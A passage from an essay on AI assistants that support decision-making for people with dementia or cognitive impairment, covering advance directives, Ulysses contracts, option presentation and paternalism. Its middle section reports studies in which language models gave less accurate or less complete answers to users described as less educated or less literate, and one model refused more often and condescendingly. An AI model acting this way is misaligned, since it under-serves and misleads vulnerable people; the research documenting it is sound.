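Philosophers debated a harsher version of this conflict long before anyone proposed AI advisors. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who was sociable and plainly enjoying her life. Suppose that years earlier, while mentally competent, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin held that her doctors should follow the document and let her die.

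Agnieszka Jaworska, a critic of Dworkin, sets out the arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Dworkin's case rests on a distinction between *experiential* and *critical* interests. Experiential interests are interests in enjoyable experiences, and they lapse when the enjoyment does. A woman who loved dolls at six does not benefit from being given them as an adult if she no longer enjoys them. Critical interests are interests in having what one cares about come true, whether or not one experiences it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies.

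Dworkin then argues that a person's most important interests are the critical interests she defined while she was autonomous, and that they remain hers after she stops understanding them. He concludes that Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia outweighs her present pleasures.

Dworkin's argument applies only when someone has entirely lost the capacity for autonomy, by which he means the ability to act from real preferences and convictions, or from a sense of who one is. Getting lost in a complicated medical decision does not mean someone has lost that capacity. Rosa is nowhere near losing it entirely, so even on Dworkin's view, her agreement on Monday has no special authority over her refusal on Thursday.

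Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, had raised two objections to this kind of reasoning in 1986. The first is that a decision can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can now help the woman who had them, and the present patient would like to live. Dworkin can answer this with the example of the sailor's boat. The second objection is that severe dementia may leave a different individual in the same body, since on one influential theory a person continues to exist only as long as enough of their psychology does, and one person has no right to sign away another's treatment. Dresser has also argued that nothing ensures that people who sign such documents know what life with dementia is like.

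In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premises about which abilities people lose to dementia. She divides what he calls the capacity for autonomy into two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska argues that as long as people can hold values, their present values have authority, even if they can't work out how to act on them, and other people should help them do so.

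Seana Shiffrin would require even less of the patient, since she thinks the ability to make choices and control one's own experience already deserves protection. Jeff McMahan agrees with Dresser that the link between the two selves weakens as their psychological ties do, but in a case like Margo's he sides with the earlier self, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska replies that surrogates should compare what is at stake for each self. If the earlier woman had only a mild preference for dying, the present one's interest in survival should take priority. Jaworska thinks it should usually take priority even over a serious wish to give one's life a fitting end, because a few years of dementia do limited damage to the story of a whole life.

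Dworkin's view is strongest when the earlier value was a conviction and the present wish is slight. If a lifelong vegetarian with advanced dementia reached for her neighbour's sausages and staff began serving her meat every day, many of her friends would feel that the staff had wronged her, however much she enjoyed it. But if she had become frightened of the dining room, it would be cruel to keep taking her there just because she used to believe in eating with other people. For most decisions about daily life, Jaworska's position seems the best of these, and it fits the idea of supported decision-making because other people work out what to do from the values the person supplies. However, someone has to judge whether the vegetarian still values anything about animals, and a few lines of chat will rarely show that.

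### Instructions to a future self

People with episodic illnesses sometimes try to settle the conflict in advance. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, someone who is well asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could safely hear the Sirens sing. According to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, these directives differ from ordinary psychiatric advance directives because people can't revoke them in the circumstances they cover.

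Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and found that only the Netherlands had specific legislation on these directives. Under the Dutch law, an independent doctor must confirm that the person has capacity when they write the directive. The directive must state when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic episode may already have caused harm. Very few people use the system; of the 15,655 care authorisations that courts issued in 2023, an average of only about three a month were based on such directives, according to the Dutch monitoring report *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (Dwang in de zorg, 2024).

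Self-binding directives are popular with people who might need them. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of a British charity, and 77 per cent of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder thought the directives a good idea. Of the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking. However, fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think such directives are a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Some opponents had strong reasons. Of the 65 who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell, and one described mania as a happy and productive time. Others worried that they would change their minds and forget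 to update the plan.

There is less evidence on whether these directives work. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23 and 25 per cent, but these covered advance statements in general, not just self-binding ones. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, including seven patients who had a directive. Some participants thought that directives could prevent compulsory treatment. A directive can remind people of what they wanted when they were well, and they may then accept help voluntarily. The researchers recruited the patients through their clinicians, so the study may have missed people who had fallen out with their doctors over a directive.

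Another difficulty is deciding when a directive takes effect. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that supporters usually intend such contracts to apply while the patient is most likely still legally competent, which would mean overruling someone who has the right to refuse. Most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost capacity, and that the loss would be clear. But Scholten and colleagues report that loss of capacity can be hard to establish when the first warning signs appear, which is when early treatment would help most.

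Ulysses contracts suit bipolar disorder because people recover between episodes. They can draw on earlier episodes when they write the contract, and after a later one they can say whether it was right. Someone with progressive dementia has never experienced the state the contract covers and will not regain the capacity to revise it.

The surgical patient from the first section is a better candidate. Before her operation, she could tell the assistant that she agrees to anything when she is drugged, and ask it not to treat a yes to the rehabilitation unit as her answer until she has repeated it with a clear head. Rosa could leave a milder instruction on a good morning, such as "I get gloomy after lunch, so ask me again the next day before you do anything." The assistant would only remind her and wait. The instruction would not bind her, so if she cancelled it one gloomy afternoon, the assistant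 would have to accept that.

### When Rosa says yes on Monday and no on Thursday

Rosa needs a procedure that does not make her argue for either answer. The one below draws on the arguments and human practices described so far, but it still needs testing with users.

The assistant should first check where the older wish came from. If it inferred the wish from Rosa's bank statements or got it from her niece, Rosa's present answer replaces it. Funer and Hempeler's ranking supports this, because it puts the current choice of a person with capacity above anything inferred. Monday's yes came from Rosa herself, so it deserves more weight than an inferred or second-hand wish.

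The assistant should then consider that one of the two answers may be noise. Lang's three diagnoses leave this out because he assumes that communication has not broken down. Suppose that Rosa's answers reflect her settled wish 80 per cent of the time. Even if she does not change her mind, her answers on two different days will differ 32 per cent of the time, or 48 per cent of the time if her answers are only 60 per cent reliable. If there was a 10 per cent chance that she would really change her mind between Monday and Thursday, the switch raises that probability to 19 per cent in the first case and 11 per cent in the second. Most such switches need no explanation, and asking Rosa for one would encourage her to make it up.

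So the assistant asks again, on another morning and another afternoon, and reverses the question by asking whether she would like to stay in her house. It can also show her photographs of the two kitchens and ask where she would rather have breakfast. It should get her new answer before mentioning the old ones, because if it begins with "On Monday you said yes", she may simply say yes again. Afterwards it can show her all her answers and ask whether any look wrong.

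If the answers still conflict, more questions are unlikely to help, and Rosa should try staying in the flat. The stay has to be long enough to include a bad afternoon, since that may be when she says no.

Meanwhile, the assistant can follow Rosa's answer today on anything she could easily undo. She can join the waiting list on Monday and lose little by coming off it on Thursday, or rent the flat for three months and keep the house. Before the assistant helps with anything she couldn't easily undo, such as selling the house, it can wait until she has given the same answer on several days.

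This rule favours Rosa staying where she is, because staying requires no action. The assistant should therefore tell her plainly what waiting involves, such as another winter of climbing the stairs. Some steps can also be reversed in principle but not in practice. After six months in the flat, Rosa may no longer be able to manage the cooker in her old kitchen.

The value profile should keep both wishes, with the day, the hour and the wording of each question. Merging them into "unsure" would lose potentially useful information. Three yeses in the morning and three noes in the afternoon could mean that Rosa dreads everything when she is tired, or that she expects the flat to be pleasant until lunch and lonely afterwards. A visit at four o'clock would help to show which.

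If Rosa's answers still conflict when an irreversible step is due, the assistant should bring in another person, ideally someone she named while she was sure of her choice. People with a Ulysses contract similarly rely on someone they trust to spot early signs of relapse. If that person stands to gain from the sale of the house, somebody neutral should be there as well. The assistant should give them the dated answers without saying which ones reflect the real Rosa.

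Even then there may be no right answer. Suppose Rosa has stayed in the flat twice, for a week each time, and still says yes about half the time. Lang accepts the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that some options are so evenly matched that a person cannot discover which is better and has to decide between them. Rosa can decide, but she decides one thing on Monday and another on Thursday, and there is no more reason to treat one decision as final than the other.

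A deadline makes this worse. If the flat goes to the next applicant on Friday, waiting amounts to refusing it, and there may not be another vacancy for two years. The assistant can ask the manager for more time, but if he says no, the procedure has no further steps.

Slow change is the hardest to interpret. Over eighteen months, Rosa's answers might drift from mostly no to mostly yes while her memory gets worse. She may have come to accept the flat, or she may have forgotten what the house meant to her. Jaworska would ask what Rosa still values and whether the move would serve it. Dworkin would let her old refusals decide only if her decline had gone much further. Her niece and her doctor could accept all of this and still disagree about whether she should move.

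## Presenting options and advice in a short exchange

Even if Rosa knew what she wanted, she would still have to find out which flats are available, how they differ and what she would give up by taking one. That could take a fortnight, and she has only a few minutes each morning. An assistant can do much of this work for her, but some parts of a decision are safer to hand over than others.

### Dividing the work

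Making a decision involves finding the options, comparing them, judging which is best, and keeping track of it all. Psychologists call the use of notes, reminders or software to reduce this mental effort *cognitive offloading*. It may suit older people especially well because, as *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) explains, ageing tends to weaken memory and slow thinking, which makes it harder to search for information, weigh complex options or decide about something new.

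Remembering is the safest job to give the assistant, since a dated note of what Rosa saw at each of the two flats favours neither. Finding options saves her the most effort but is riskier, because she can't choose a flat that the assistant never mentions. The risk of comparing falls between the two. The assistant can put the rents side by side without influencing her much, but if it leaves out the gardens, it has partly decided what she bases her choice on. Rosa should do the judging herself. Whether the assistant may also recommend one flat is a separate question about steering.

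*Transforming Perceptions* (2025), a review of generative AI for people with cognitive disabilities, calls an AI assistant for this group a "cognitive copilot". It would help with schedules, budgets and getting around a city, explain other people's behaviour, and put the user's wishes into words that others understand. The review proposes a framework and reports no experiment. It lists help with decisions alongside reminders and directions, but people notice a wrong turn much sooner than they notice that the assistant left out an option.

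### The Kobe experiment

*Preference-Aligned Options from Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline* (Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025), from Kobe University, is the most relevant experiment on having AI search for options. In it, 56 younger and 74 older adults chose music for a familiar situation, a road trip, and an unfamiliar one, a journey into space. Participants first thought of candidate songs from memory and chose one. In the AI version, they gave their preferences, such as favourite genres and decades, and chose from five songs that GPT-4o suggested. They rated how hard each choice was and how satisfied they were with it. They also took an intelligence test that covered working memory, processing speed, verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning.

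Both age groups found choosing easier with the suggestions, particularly for the space journey. Without suggestions, older people thought of fewer songs than younger people did. Older people who thought of fewer songs found the choice harder and were less satisfied with it.

The main claim is that the suggestions weakened the link between lower cognitive function and finding the choice harder and less satisfying. The correlations for the older group only partly support this. With 74 people, any correlation weaker than about 0.23 could easily be due to chance.

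| Link with overall test score (older adults) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, road trip | −0.29 | −0.06 |
| Difficulty, space journey | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction, road trip | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction, space journey | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The link with difficulty nearly vanished for the road trip, but for the space journey it was weak to begin with and hardly changed. Even the road-trip drop falls just short of statistical significance on a standard test for comparing two correlations in the same group. People with poorer verbal comprehension still found the space choice harder when they had the suggestions. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest this may be because verbal knowledge helps people compare the AI's suggestions.

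Another problem is that everyone did the version without AI first, so some of the drop in difficulty may come from practice at choosing. The suggestions helped younger people more than older people, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They think comparing five songs may have tired the older group, or that older people may have trusted the AI less.

### Does unchanged satisfaction show autonomy?

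Participants were about equally satisfied with and without AI, which Ishibashi and colleagues take as a sign that they kept their autonomy. They reason that satisfaction depends on feeling involved and in control, so it should have fallen if the AI had taken over the choice.

This inference is weak because the experiment never measured autonomy, and satisfaction depends on other things too. Older participants who found a choice harder were generally less satisfied with it, so one might expect easier choices to raise satisfaction. Satisfaction stayed level, so something may have cancelled the gain, possibly a weaker sense of having chosen. A more ordinary explanation, which the researchers mention, is that satisfaction was already high and it is hard to make a bad choice of song.

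People can also be satisfied with a choice they didn't make, like the volunteers who defended photographs they had rejected. A better test would give some participants a list that left out the kind of music they like best. If they were just as satisfied as everyone else, satisfaction would be a poor guide to autonomy. Researchers could also ask participants whether the choice felt like their own, and count how many rejected the whole list.

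The experiment gives some reason to let an assistant find options for Rosa, since the suggestions helped most when the situation was unfamiliar, and she has never lived in sheltered housing. It provides much less evidence about whether she would still be making the choice herself. The participants were not a dementia sample, and choosing a song has less lasting consequences than choosing a home.

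### How many options, and which

Five options may be too many. In earlier research that the Kobe team cites, older people preferred fewer options than younger people did and chose best when they had fewer. Two or three options, including staying at home, seems sensible for Rosa. But a shorter list leaves more of the decision to the assistant, which chooses what to include.

Suppose the assistant is 69 per cent confident that Rosa puts company first, and it shows her three housing schemes, all with communal lunches. There is a 31 per cent chance that she puts privacy first, in which case none of them suits her. She will probably still pick one, perhaps for a minor feature such as the curtains, and the assistant will record that she freely chose a sociable home. Next month, that record will seem to confirm the assistant's guess that she puts company first.

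The assistant can reduce this risk by including at least one option that would suit Rosa if its best guess were wrong. It should also tell her what it left out and why, for example, "There are four more, but they cost over £900 a month." She can then ask to see them. A "none of these" button also helps if it leads to a different list and doesn't end the conversation.

Some people first need to know that they are allowed to choose. *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes a digital assistant called "It's my life! I choose it", which opens with exercises on what a choice is and what a person can and cannot choose. Users then answer questions about their past and present, consider which values matter to them, and finally plan for housing, work, relationships and leisure. After adults with Down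 syndrome used it, their plans were richer, and they reported higher self-esteem and less worry. The developers evaluated their own product by comparing users before and after, so some of the gain may come from the attention users received. The same team's home-assistance system, which gives reminders and monitors the front door, was tested more rigorously. People with intellectual disabilities who used it for six months improved more on average than a comparison group who played games on a tablet.

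The opening exercises seem worth copying for users like Jane, who had only ever lived in her mother's house. Neither tool is an advice chatbot, though, and working through a life plan takes far longer than a short exchange.

### Words, pictures and memory

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is drafting guidance on supported decision-making online as one of its *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026). W3C does not yet endorse this early draft, and designers should read it as informed suggestions, not as proof of what works. The draft also refers them to W3C's longer guide, *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities*.

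The draft recommends plain language and a layout that keeps every option in view, so that people with poor short-term memory can see the advantages and disadvantages without remembering them. Its example is a table that compares two hotels on nine points, including cost, cleanliness, breakfast and cancellation. Rosa doesn't need the two rows that are the same for both hotels. The table also gives one hotel's cancellation charge as $200 for two nights, although a night there costs $110. The error is trivial, but someone who relies on the table because she can't keep figures in her head is unlikely to notice it. Software should therefore calculate and check the figures in any summary before a user sees it.

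Pictures and video clips can also replace a lot of words, according to W3C. Speech helps people who find reading hard, but they can't look back at a spoken list. Rosa would have to remember the first flat while she listened to the second. The assistant can read each option aloud while its photograph and a few words stay on the screen.

The assistant should ask one question at a time and avoid combining two in one sentence, as in "Would you like the ground floor and is Tuesday all right?" W3C adds that people need to know what information a task will require before they begin, and how far they have got once they are under way. If a booking needs Rosa's bank card, the assistant should say so at the start, while she still has the energy to fetch it.

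A summary saves Rosa from starting again the next day. It should contain the facts she has heard, her answers in her own words, and anything still undecided. The assistant can open with the facts ("You visited two flats last week") and show her earlier answers only after she has given today's. She should also decide who else can read the summary. W3C gives the example of someone who welcomes help with grocery shopping but would like to buy cigarettes in private.

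The draft also recommends that people demonstrate their understanding rather than just tick a box, but someone could answer its sample question, "Can I leave at any time?", correctly by guessing. The assistant should ask Rosa about the fact most likely to change her decision, because asking her to repeat everything would turn the conversation into a memory test.

She also needs an obvious way to stop, such as a large button that stays in the same place, and a way to reach a human. Stopping should save her progress without counting as an answer. If the button cancelled her place on a waiting list, she would soon learn not to use it.

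### What simple answers leave out

A short answer can be easy to follow and still leave out the one thing Rosa needed to know. W3C mentions cheap airline tickets, which often turn out not to include a meal. Similarly, a summary of the sheltered flat may lead her to the wrong decision if it doesn't mention that the manager goes home at six.

Language models seem to leave out more when the person asking sounds less knowledgeable. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese and varied the wording to produce 4,320 prompts. Some prompts used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in the less technical, less organised language of someone with low health literacy. All five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, left out more important content when the wording suggested low health literacy.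 They were also vaguer about what to do next. Chatty wording alone made almost no difference to how much they left out.

The average effect was small, at 0.117 points on a five-point scale, and reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Xu and colleagues did not test whether readers understood less or made worse decisions. But the scoring did not penalise plain wording, so the models were cutting content as well as jargon, and a user cannot tell what is missing from an otherwise accurate answer.

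An earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the description was of someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The results for the science questions were less uniform. Claude also refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, against 3.6 per cent when there was no description. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, and in one it told the user that the terminology was beyond their experience "in your small village".

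These models are now old, and the invented descriptions were close to caricature. Newer tests give mixed results. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on factual questions, varying the asker's reading level across three levels, among other traits, and reported important gaps in robustness. However, its example of a low reading level is "a young student", which confuses reading level with age. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that most models' factual answers stayed fairly similar whoever was asking, with an average similarity of 0.89 for GPT-5 and 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 means identical. But this score measures similarity rather than accuracy, and a model that rightly used simpler words for one person would score lower.

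The largest of these studies, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested how a prompt's fluency affects the reply. It used a language model to translate real Chinese writing-help requests into English at different levels of proficiency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The replies mirrored the prompts' thin content and limited vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of a prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a reply 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, replies from a model ten times larger were about 0.21 points better. Part of the drop in quality with less fluent prompts may be unavoidable, because the prompts with the poorest content were also vaguer about what the user wanted.

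This is a problem for a personalised advisor, because a profile noting that Rosa has memory problems and needs short sentences resembles the descriptions that made older models less accurate. It would be safer for the assistant to work in two steps. It first turns her question into a clear, complete one, checks with her if the meaning is in doubt, and answers it without any information about her reading or memory. It uses her settings only after that, to shorten the answer.

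The shortened version needs its own check for missing content. The *MIRA* benchmark lists what a complete answer to each question should contain, and a designer could write a similar list for a tenancy. It might include the full monthly cost, the notice period, what happens in an emergency at night, and anything Rosa could not undo. If the shortened version omits any of these, the assistant puts it back.

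Instructing a model to keep the content constant helps some models more than others. When Xu and colleagues tried this, Claude's score for omissions improved by 0.184 points and Qwen's by 0.128, but DeepSeek's got slightly worse. These are averages over all the phrasings, so they do not show that the gap between more and less literate questions narrowed.

### Making people think first

A user who receives a clear, complete answer may still accept it without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of preventing this. About 200 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their minds, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

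People in these groups followed bad advice less often than people who received only a suggestion with an explanation, although they still followed some of it. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. People who dislike such thinking gained less, and they may be the most inclined to accept whatever advice they are shown.

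Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which can differ from how much they can manage. The surgical patient may enjoy hard problems but be unable to face one this week, and the experiment does not show how she would respond. A long reflection exercise would probably make her give up. Two lighter versions seem worth testing with users like her. The assistant could ask one easy question before it shows any options, so that her own concern comes first, or leave a night between the advice and the decision, which takes no effort.

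The barrister could easily complete a reflection exercise, but it might not help him much. If he has to state a decision before he sees the advice, he may spend the next ten minutes defending that decision.

### An exchange with Rosa

The exchange below is invented and untested. It has three turns for each side and covers only where Rosa might try a two-night stay, because she can easily reverse that decision.

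The assistant begins at ten in the morning, when Rosa is usually at her best. "Good morning, Rosa. Today's question is where to try a two-night stay. You aren't deciding whether to move, and you can press the red button to stop. What would you most like to find out while you're there?" The assistant keeps the decision small and asks what matters to her before presenting options that could influence her answer. It doesn't mention what she said on Monday or Thursday about moving.

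"Whether I'd sleep," says Rosa. "I can't be doing with noise." Her profile has entries about company and privacy but nothing about noise, so this open question was worth asking. The assistant records her exact words.

It then shows photographs of two buildings and of her own front door, and reads out the text beneath them. "Mill House is quiet at night, but if you were taken ill, help would take about forty minutes. Elm Court has someone there all night, but the bedrooms face a main road. Or you could stay at home for now. Which would you like?" It gives one advantage and one drawback for each flat, and mentions noise because she asked about it. Details of the lunches at Elm Court are on a card she can open, next to a button for other places.

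Rosa says, "The quiet one." That was the option she heard first, so she isn't just repeating the last thing the assistant said. The assistant doesn't ask for a reason because she has already given one.

The assistant replies, "I'll ask Mill House for two nights next week, and you can cancel up to the day before. If you felt ill there in the night, what would happen?" It tells her what it is about to do and how she can cancel, then checks the one fact that might change her mind.

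"I'd pull the cord and wait," says Rosa. "Forty minutes, was it? I can put up with that for two nights." She has understood and weighed the risk, so the assistant sends the request and prints a card with the dates, the warning about night-time help and the number to ring if she wants to cancel. If she had said that the nurse would come straight up, the assistant would have held the request, told her it had explained badly, and tried again the next morning.

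## Deciding how far the assistant may steer the choice

In the invented exchange about a two-night stay, the assistant doesn't tell Rosa which building to choose, but it decides which two she sees and would have held back her request if she had misunderstood the night-time help. An assistant can't avoid steering people a little, since one option has to come first on the screen. *Information Cocoons on Social Media* (2024) similarly argues, about markets and regulators, that somebody always frames the choice. A designer therefore has to decide how strongly the assistant may steer, and on what grounds.

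### From informing to acting

The forms of steering below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the assistant might do | What Rosa must do to get her own way |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell her that help takes forty minutes at night | Nothing |
| Ranking | Put Mill House at the top because it is quiet | Look past the first option |
| Recommendation | Say that Mill House would suit her better | Disagree |
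| Default | Book Mill House unless she objects by Friday | Notice, remember and object |
| Delay | Hold her booking until the next morning | Ask again |
| Alerting another person | Tell her niece that she is about to sign a lease | Deal with her niece as well |
| Refusal | Decline to send the signed lease | Send it some other way |
| Acting for her | Cancel her visit to Elm Court without asking | Find out and put it right |

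How strongly a step steers someone depends on who has to resist it. The barrister would cancel an unwanted booking in ten seconds, but Rosa may have forgotten about it by Friday, so for her a default is almost the same as the assistant acting on her behalf. A delay makes her wait one night, though she could lose the flat if somebody else takes it in the morning. She may mind an alert more than a refusal, because the assistant can't take back an alert, whereas she can get round a refusal by asking a neighbour. When the assistant does something she has asked for, such as sending her request to Mill House, it isn't steering her.

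### Soft and hard paternalism, means and ends

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg asked when the law may stop people from harming themselves. He built on John Stuart Mill's example of a man who is about to step on to an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. An onlooker may pull him back, because the man presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he turns out to know the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, the onlooker has to let him go.

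Soft paternalism allows this kind of interference only when the dangerous choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows it even when the person knows the facts and chooses freely. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

Other writers use "soft" and "hard" to describe how forceful the method is. *Information Cocoons on Social Media*, for example, classes information and nudges as soft, and coercion and incentives as hard. The same act can therefore be soft in one usage and hard in the other. Feinberg would call grabbing the man on the bridge soft paternalism, although it is forceful, and a gentle campaign to persuade a well-informed old man to give up his pipe hard paternalism.

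It also matters whether the assistant steers a person's goals or only how they pursue them. Rosa has said she wants to sleep. Recommending Mill House because it is quiet helps her do that, whereas recommending Elm Court because a woman of her age ought to care more about falls than about traffic replaces her goal with a different one.

An assistant can easily steer a person's ends by accident. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) counts it as unjustified paternalism when someone designs or buys an AI product to help a person without understanding the goals and values behind that person's idea of a good life. If an assistant wrongly concludes that Rosa puts company first, it may recommend a sociable building as a means to her ends but actually push her towards ends that aren't hers.

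Strong steering can still be soft and concerned only with means. Suppose a caller persuades Rosa to move her savings to a "safe account", and the assistant refuses to make the transfer. Refusing is one of the strongest steps in the table, but it is soft because the caller has deceived her, and it concerns only means because she wants to keep her money.

### Choice engines

In *Brave new world?* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known case for letting AI steer people. He argues that AI "choice engines" could help people overcome missing information and biases while preserving their autonomy. A person tells the engine about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours.

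The engine could also correct for common mistakes. A buyer who gives too little weight to the future, which economists call present bias, may refuse to pay $800 more for a car that would save $8,000 over ten years. The engine could point this out, or label that car the best for them.

Sunstein wants this advice to be personalised because general measures often fail to help the people who need them. Calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks both seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. The average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing the graphic warnings.

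He grades choice engines by how paternalistic they are. An engine that only lists suitable options need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one makes options it rates as bad harder to choose, for example by adding extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids them or makes them extremely hard to choose. For Rosa, the last two grades may have the same effect, because four extra clicks could be enough to stop her.

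Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, and in *Liberal AI* (2026) he adds that personalised engines can respect their dignity. He also accepts that the engines may be too coarse, relying on little more than age and income, that AI may have its own biases, and that companies may build engines to exploit people. The economists Rizzo and Whitman raised a related objection to his earlier work in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021). Their objection, which draws on Friedrich Hayek, is that whoever steers other people lacks the detailed knowledge those people have of their own lives.

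The philosopher Sarah Conly, by contrast, asks why we should insist on leaving people free to make harmful mistakes if they make so many. According to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, she would allow coercion whenever its benefits exceed its costs. But applying that test requires knowing what counts as a cost to the person, which is the hardest thing to establish about someone with low self-insight.

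In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord replies to Sunstein that a right to opt out does not preserve autonomy. He argues that an engine steering people towards what they would choose if informed and unbiased has to distinguish their biases from their preferences, so it sets the standard by which it judges them. He also expects people to lose the judgement they would need to opt out, especially those without strong habits of deliberation.

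Who decides what counts as a bias matters a great deal for Rosa. Sunstein's list includes status quo bias, an excessive preference for things as they are, and her wish to keep her house could easily be classed as that. If she wants one more summer in her garden and accepts that she may fall on the stairs next winter, that could be present bias or a sensible view of how many summers a woman of 78 should plan for. Sunstein allows for some discounting of the future because people may die before they reach it, but an engine would have to know how much discounting is reasonable for her.

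*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) suggests building AI that asks questions to prompt people to think, while limiting the complexity they face, instead of nudging them. Rosa could manage one such question in a morning, but she would still need some help that didn't depend on her thinking things through.

### When every choice looks defective

Soft paternalism is meant to limit interference by leaving informed and voluntary choices alone, but it could end up permitting an assistant to interfere in everything Rosa does. Few of her choices would count as informed and voluntary, because she forgets some of the facts, is tired by the afternoon, and tends to agree with whoever is asking. A designer who looks for a defect in her choices will find one every time, whereas nobody inspects the barrister's choices, which have defects too.

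Feinberg's partial answer is that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more voluntary it needs to be. By that standard, Rosa's choice of lunch is plainly her own, but the sale of her house might not be, and she would resent losing that decision most.

Another reply is based on the "dignity of risk". The American writer Robert Perske argued in 1972 that services for people with intellectual disabilities took this dignity from them by overprotecting them. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the argument by Tanis and Lewis, who say that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the opportunity to make choices and to take reasonable risks.

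Parents' experience shows both the appeal and the limits of letting people manage on their own. In *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 parents whose adult children had intellectual disabilities and were preparing to live more independently. Some deliberately let their children make mistakes, and one said this taught lifelong problem-solving skills. Another didn't know their son could cook a pizza in the oven until he did it. But one man stopped taking his medicine without telling his parents, who found out only when his test results came back dangerously high. Another nearly choked to death while nobody else was in the room, and spent 11 days on a ventilator.

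Designers can't use the dignity of risk to decide which risks are like the pizza, because that depends on what counts as "reasonable". The principle does correct the common mistake of assuming that people lose nothing when they are kept from taking a risk. It covers only risks that people know they are taking. If nobody tells Rosa about the forty-minute wait at Mill House, she hasn't accepted that risk.

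Philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar defend relational accounts of autonomy, arguing that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. On this view, needing her niece's explanations doesn't make Rosa's decision any less her own, just as the barrister's tax return is still his when an accountant helps him with it. This implies that her dependence on other people is not a defect, but it doesn't address ignorance or exhaustion.

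It also gives an assistant a new reason to be suspicious, because relationships can damage autonomy as well. When Rosa says she doesn't want anyone to worry about her, she may say it out of love for her niece or because her niece gets cross. *Beneficent Intelligence* notes that people may put up with unjustified paternalism because they depend on the person responsible. But an assistant that treated every considerate choice as a sign of pressure would steer Rosa more than before, so it would do better to ask her again when her niece is out.

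Neither reply sets a firm limit on soft paternalism. A more workable limit is to let the assistant do only what would repair the specific defect in the person's decision-making. If Rosa has forgotten a fact, the assistant tells her again. If she is tired, it waits until the morning. Once it has dealt with the problem, her choice stands, even if it looks unwise. Designers can also ask whether the assistant would interfere if the barrister made the same choice with the same information. If nothing repairs the defect and the harm would be serious and permanent, a human has to take over from the assistant, under whatever safeguards the law provides.

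### Leaving someone alone with a choice

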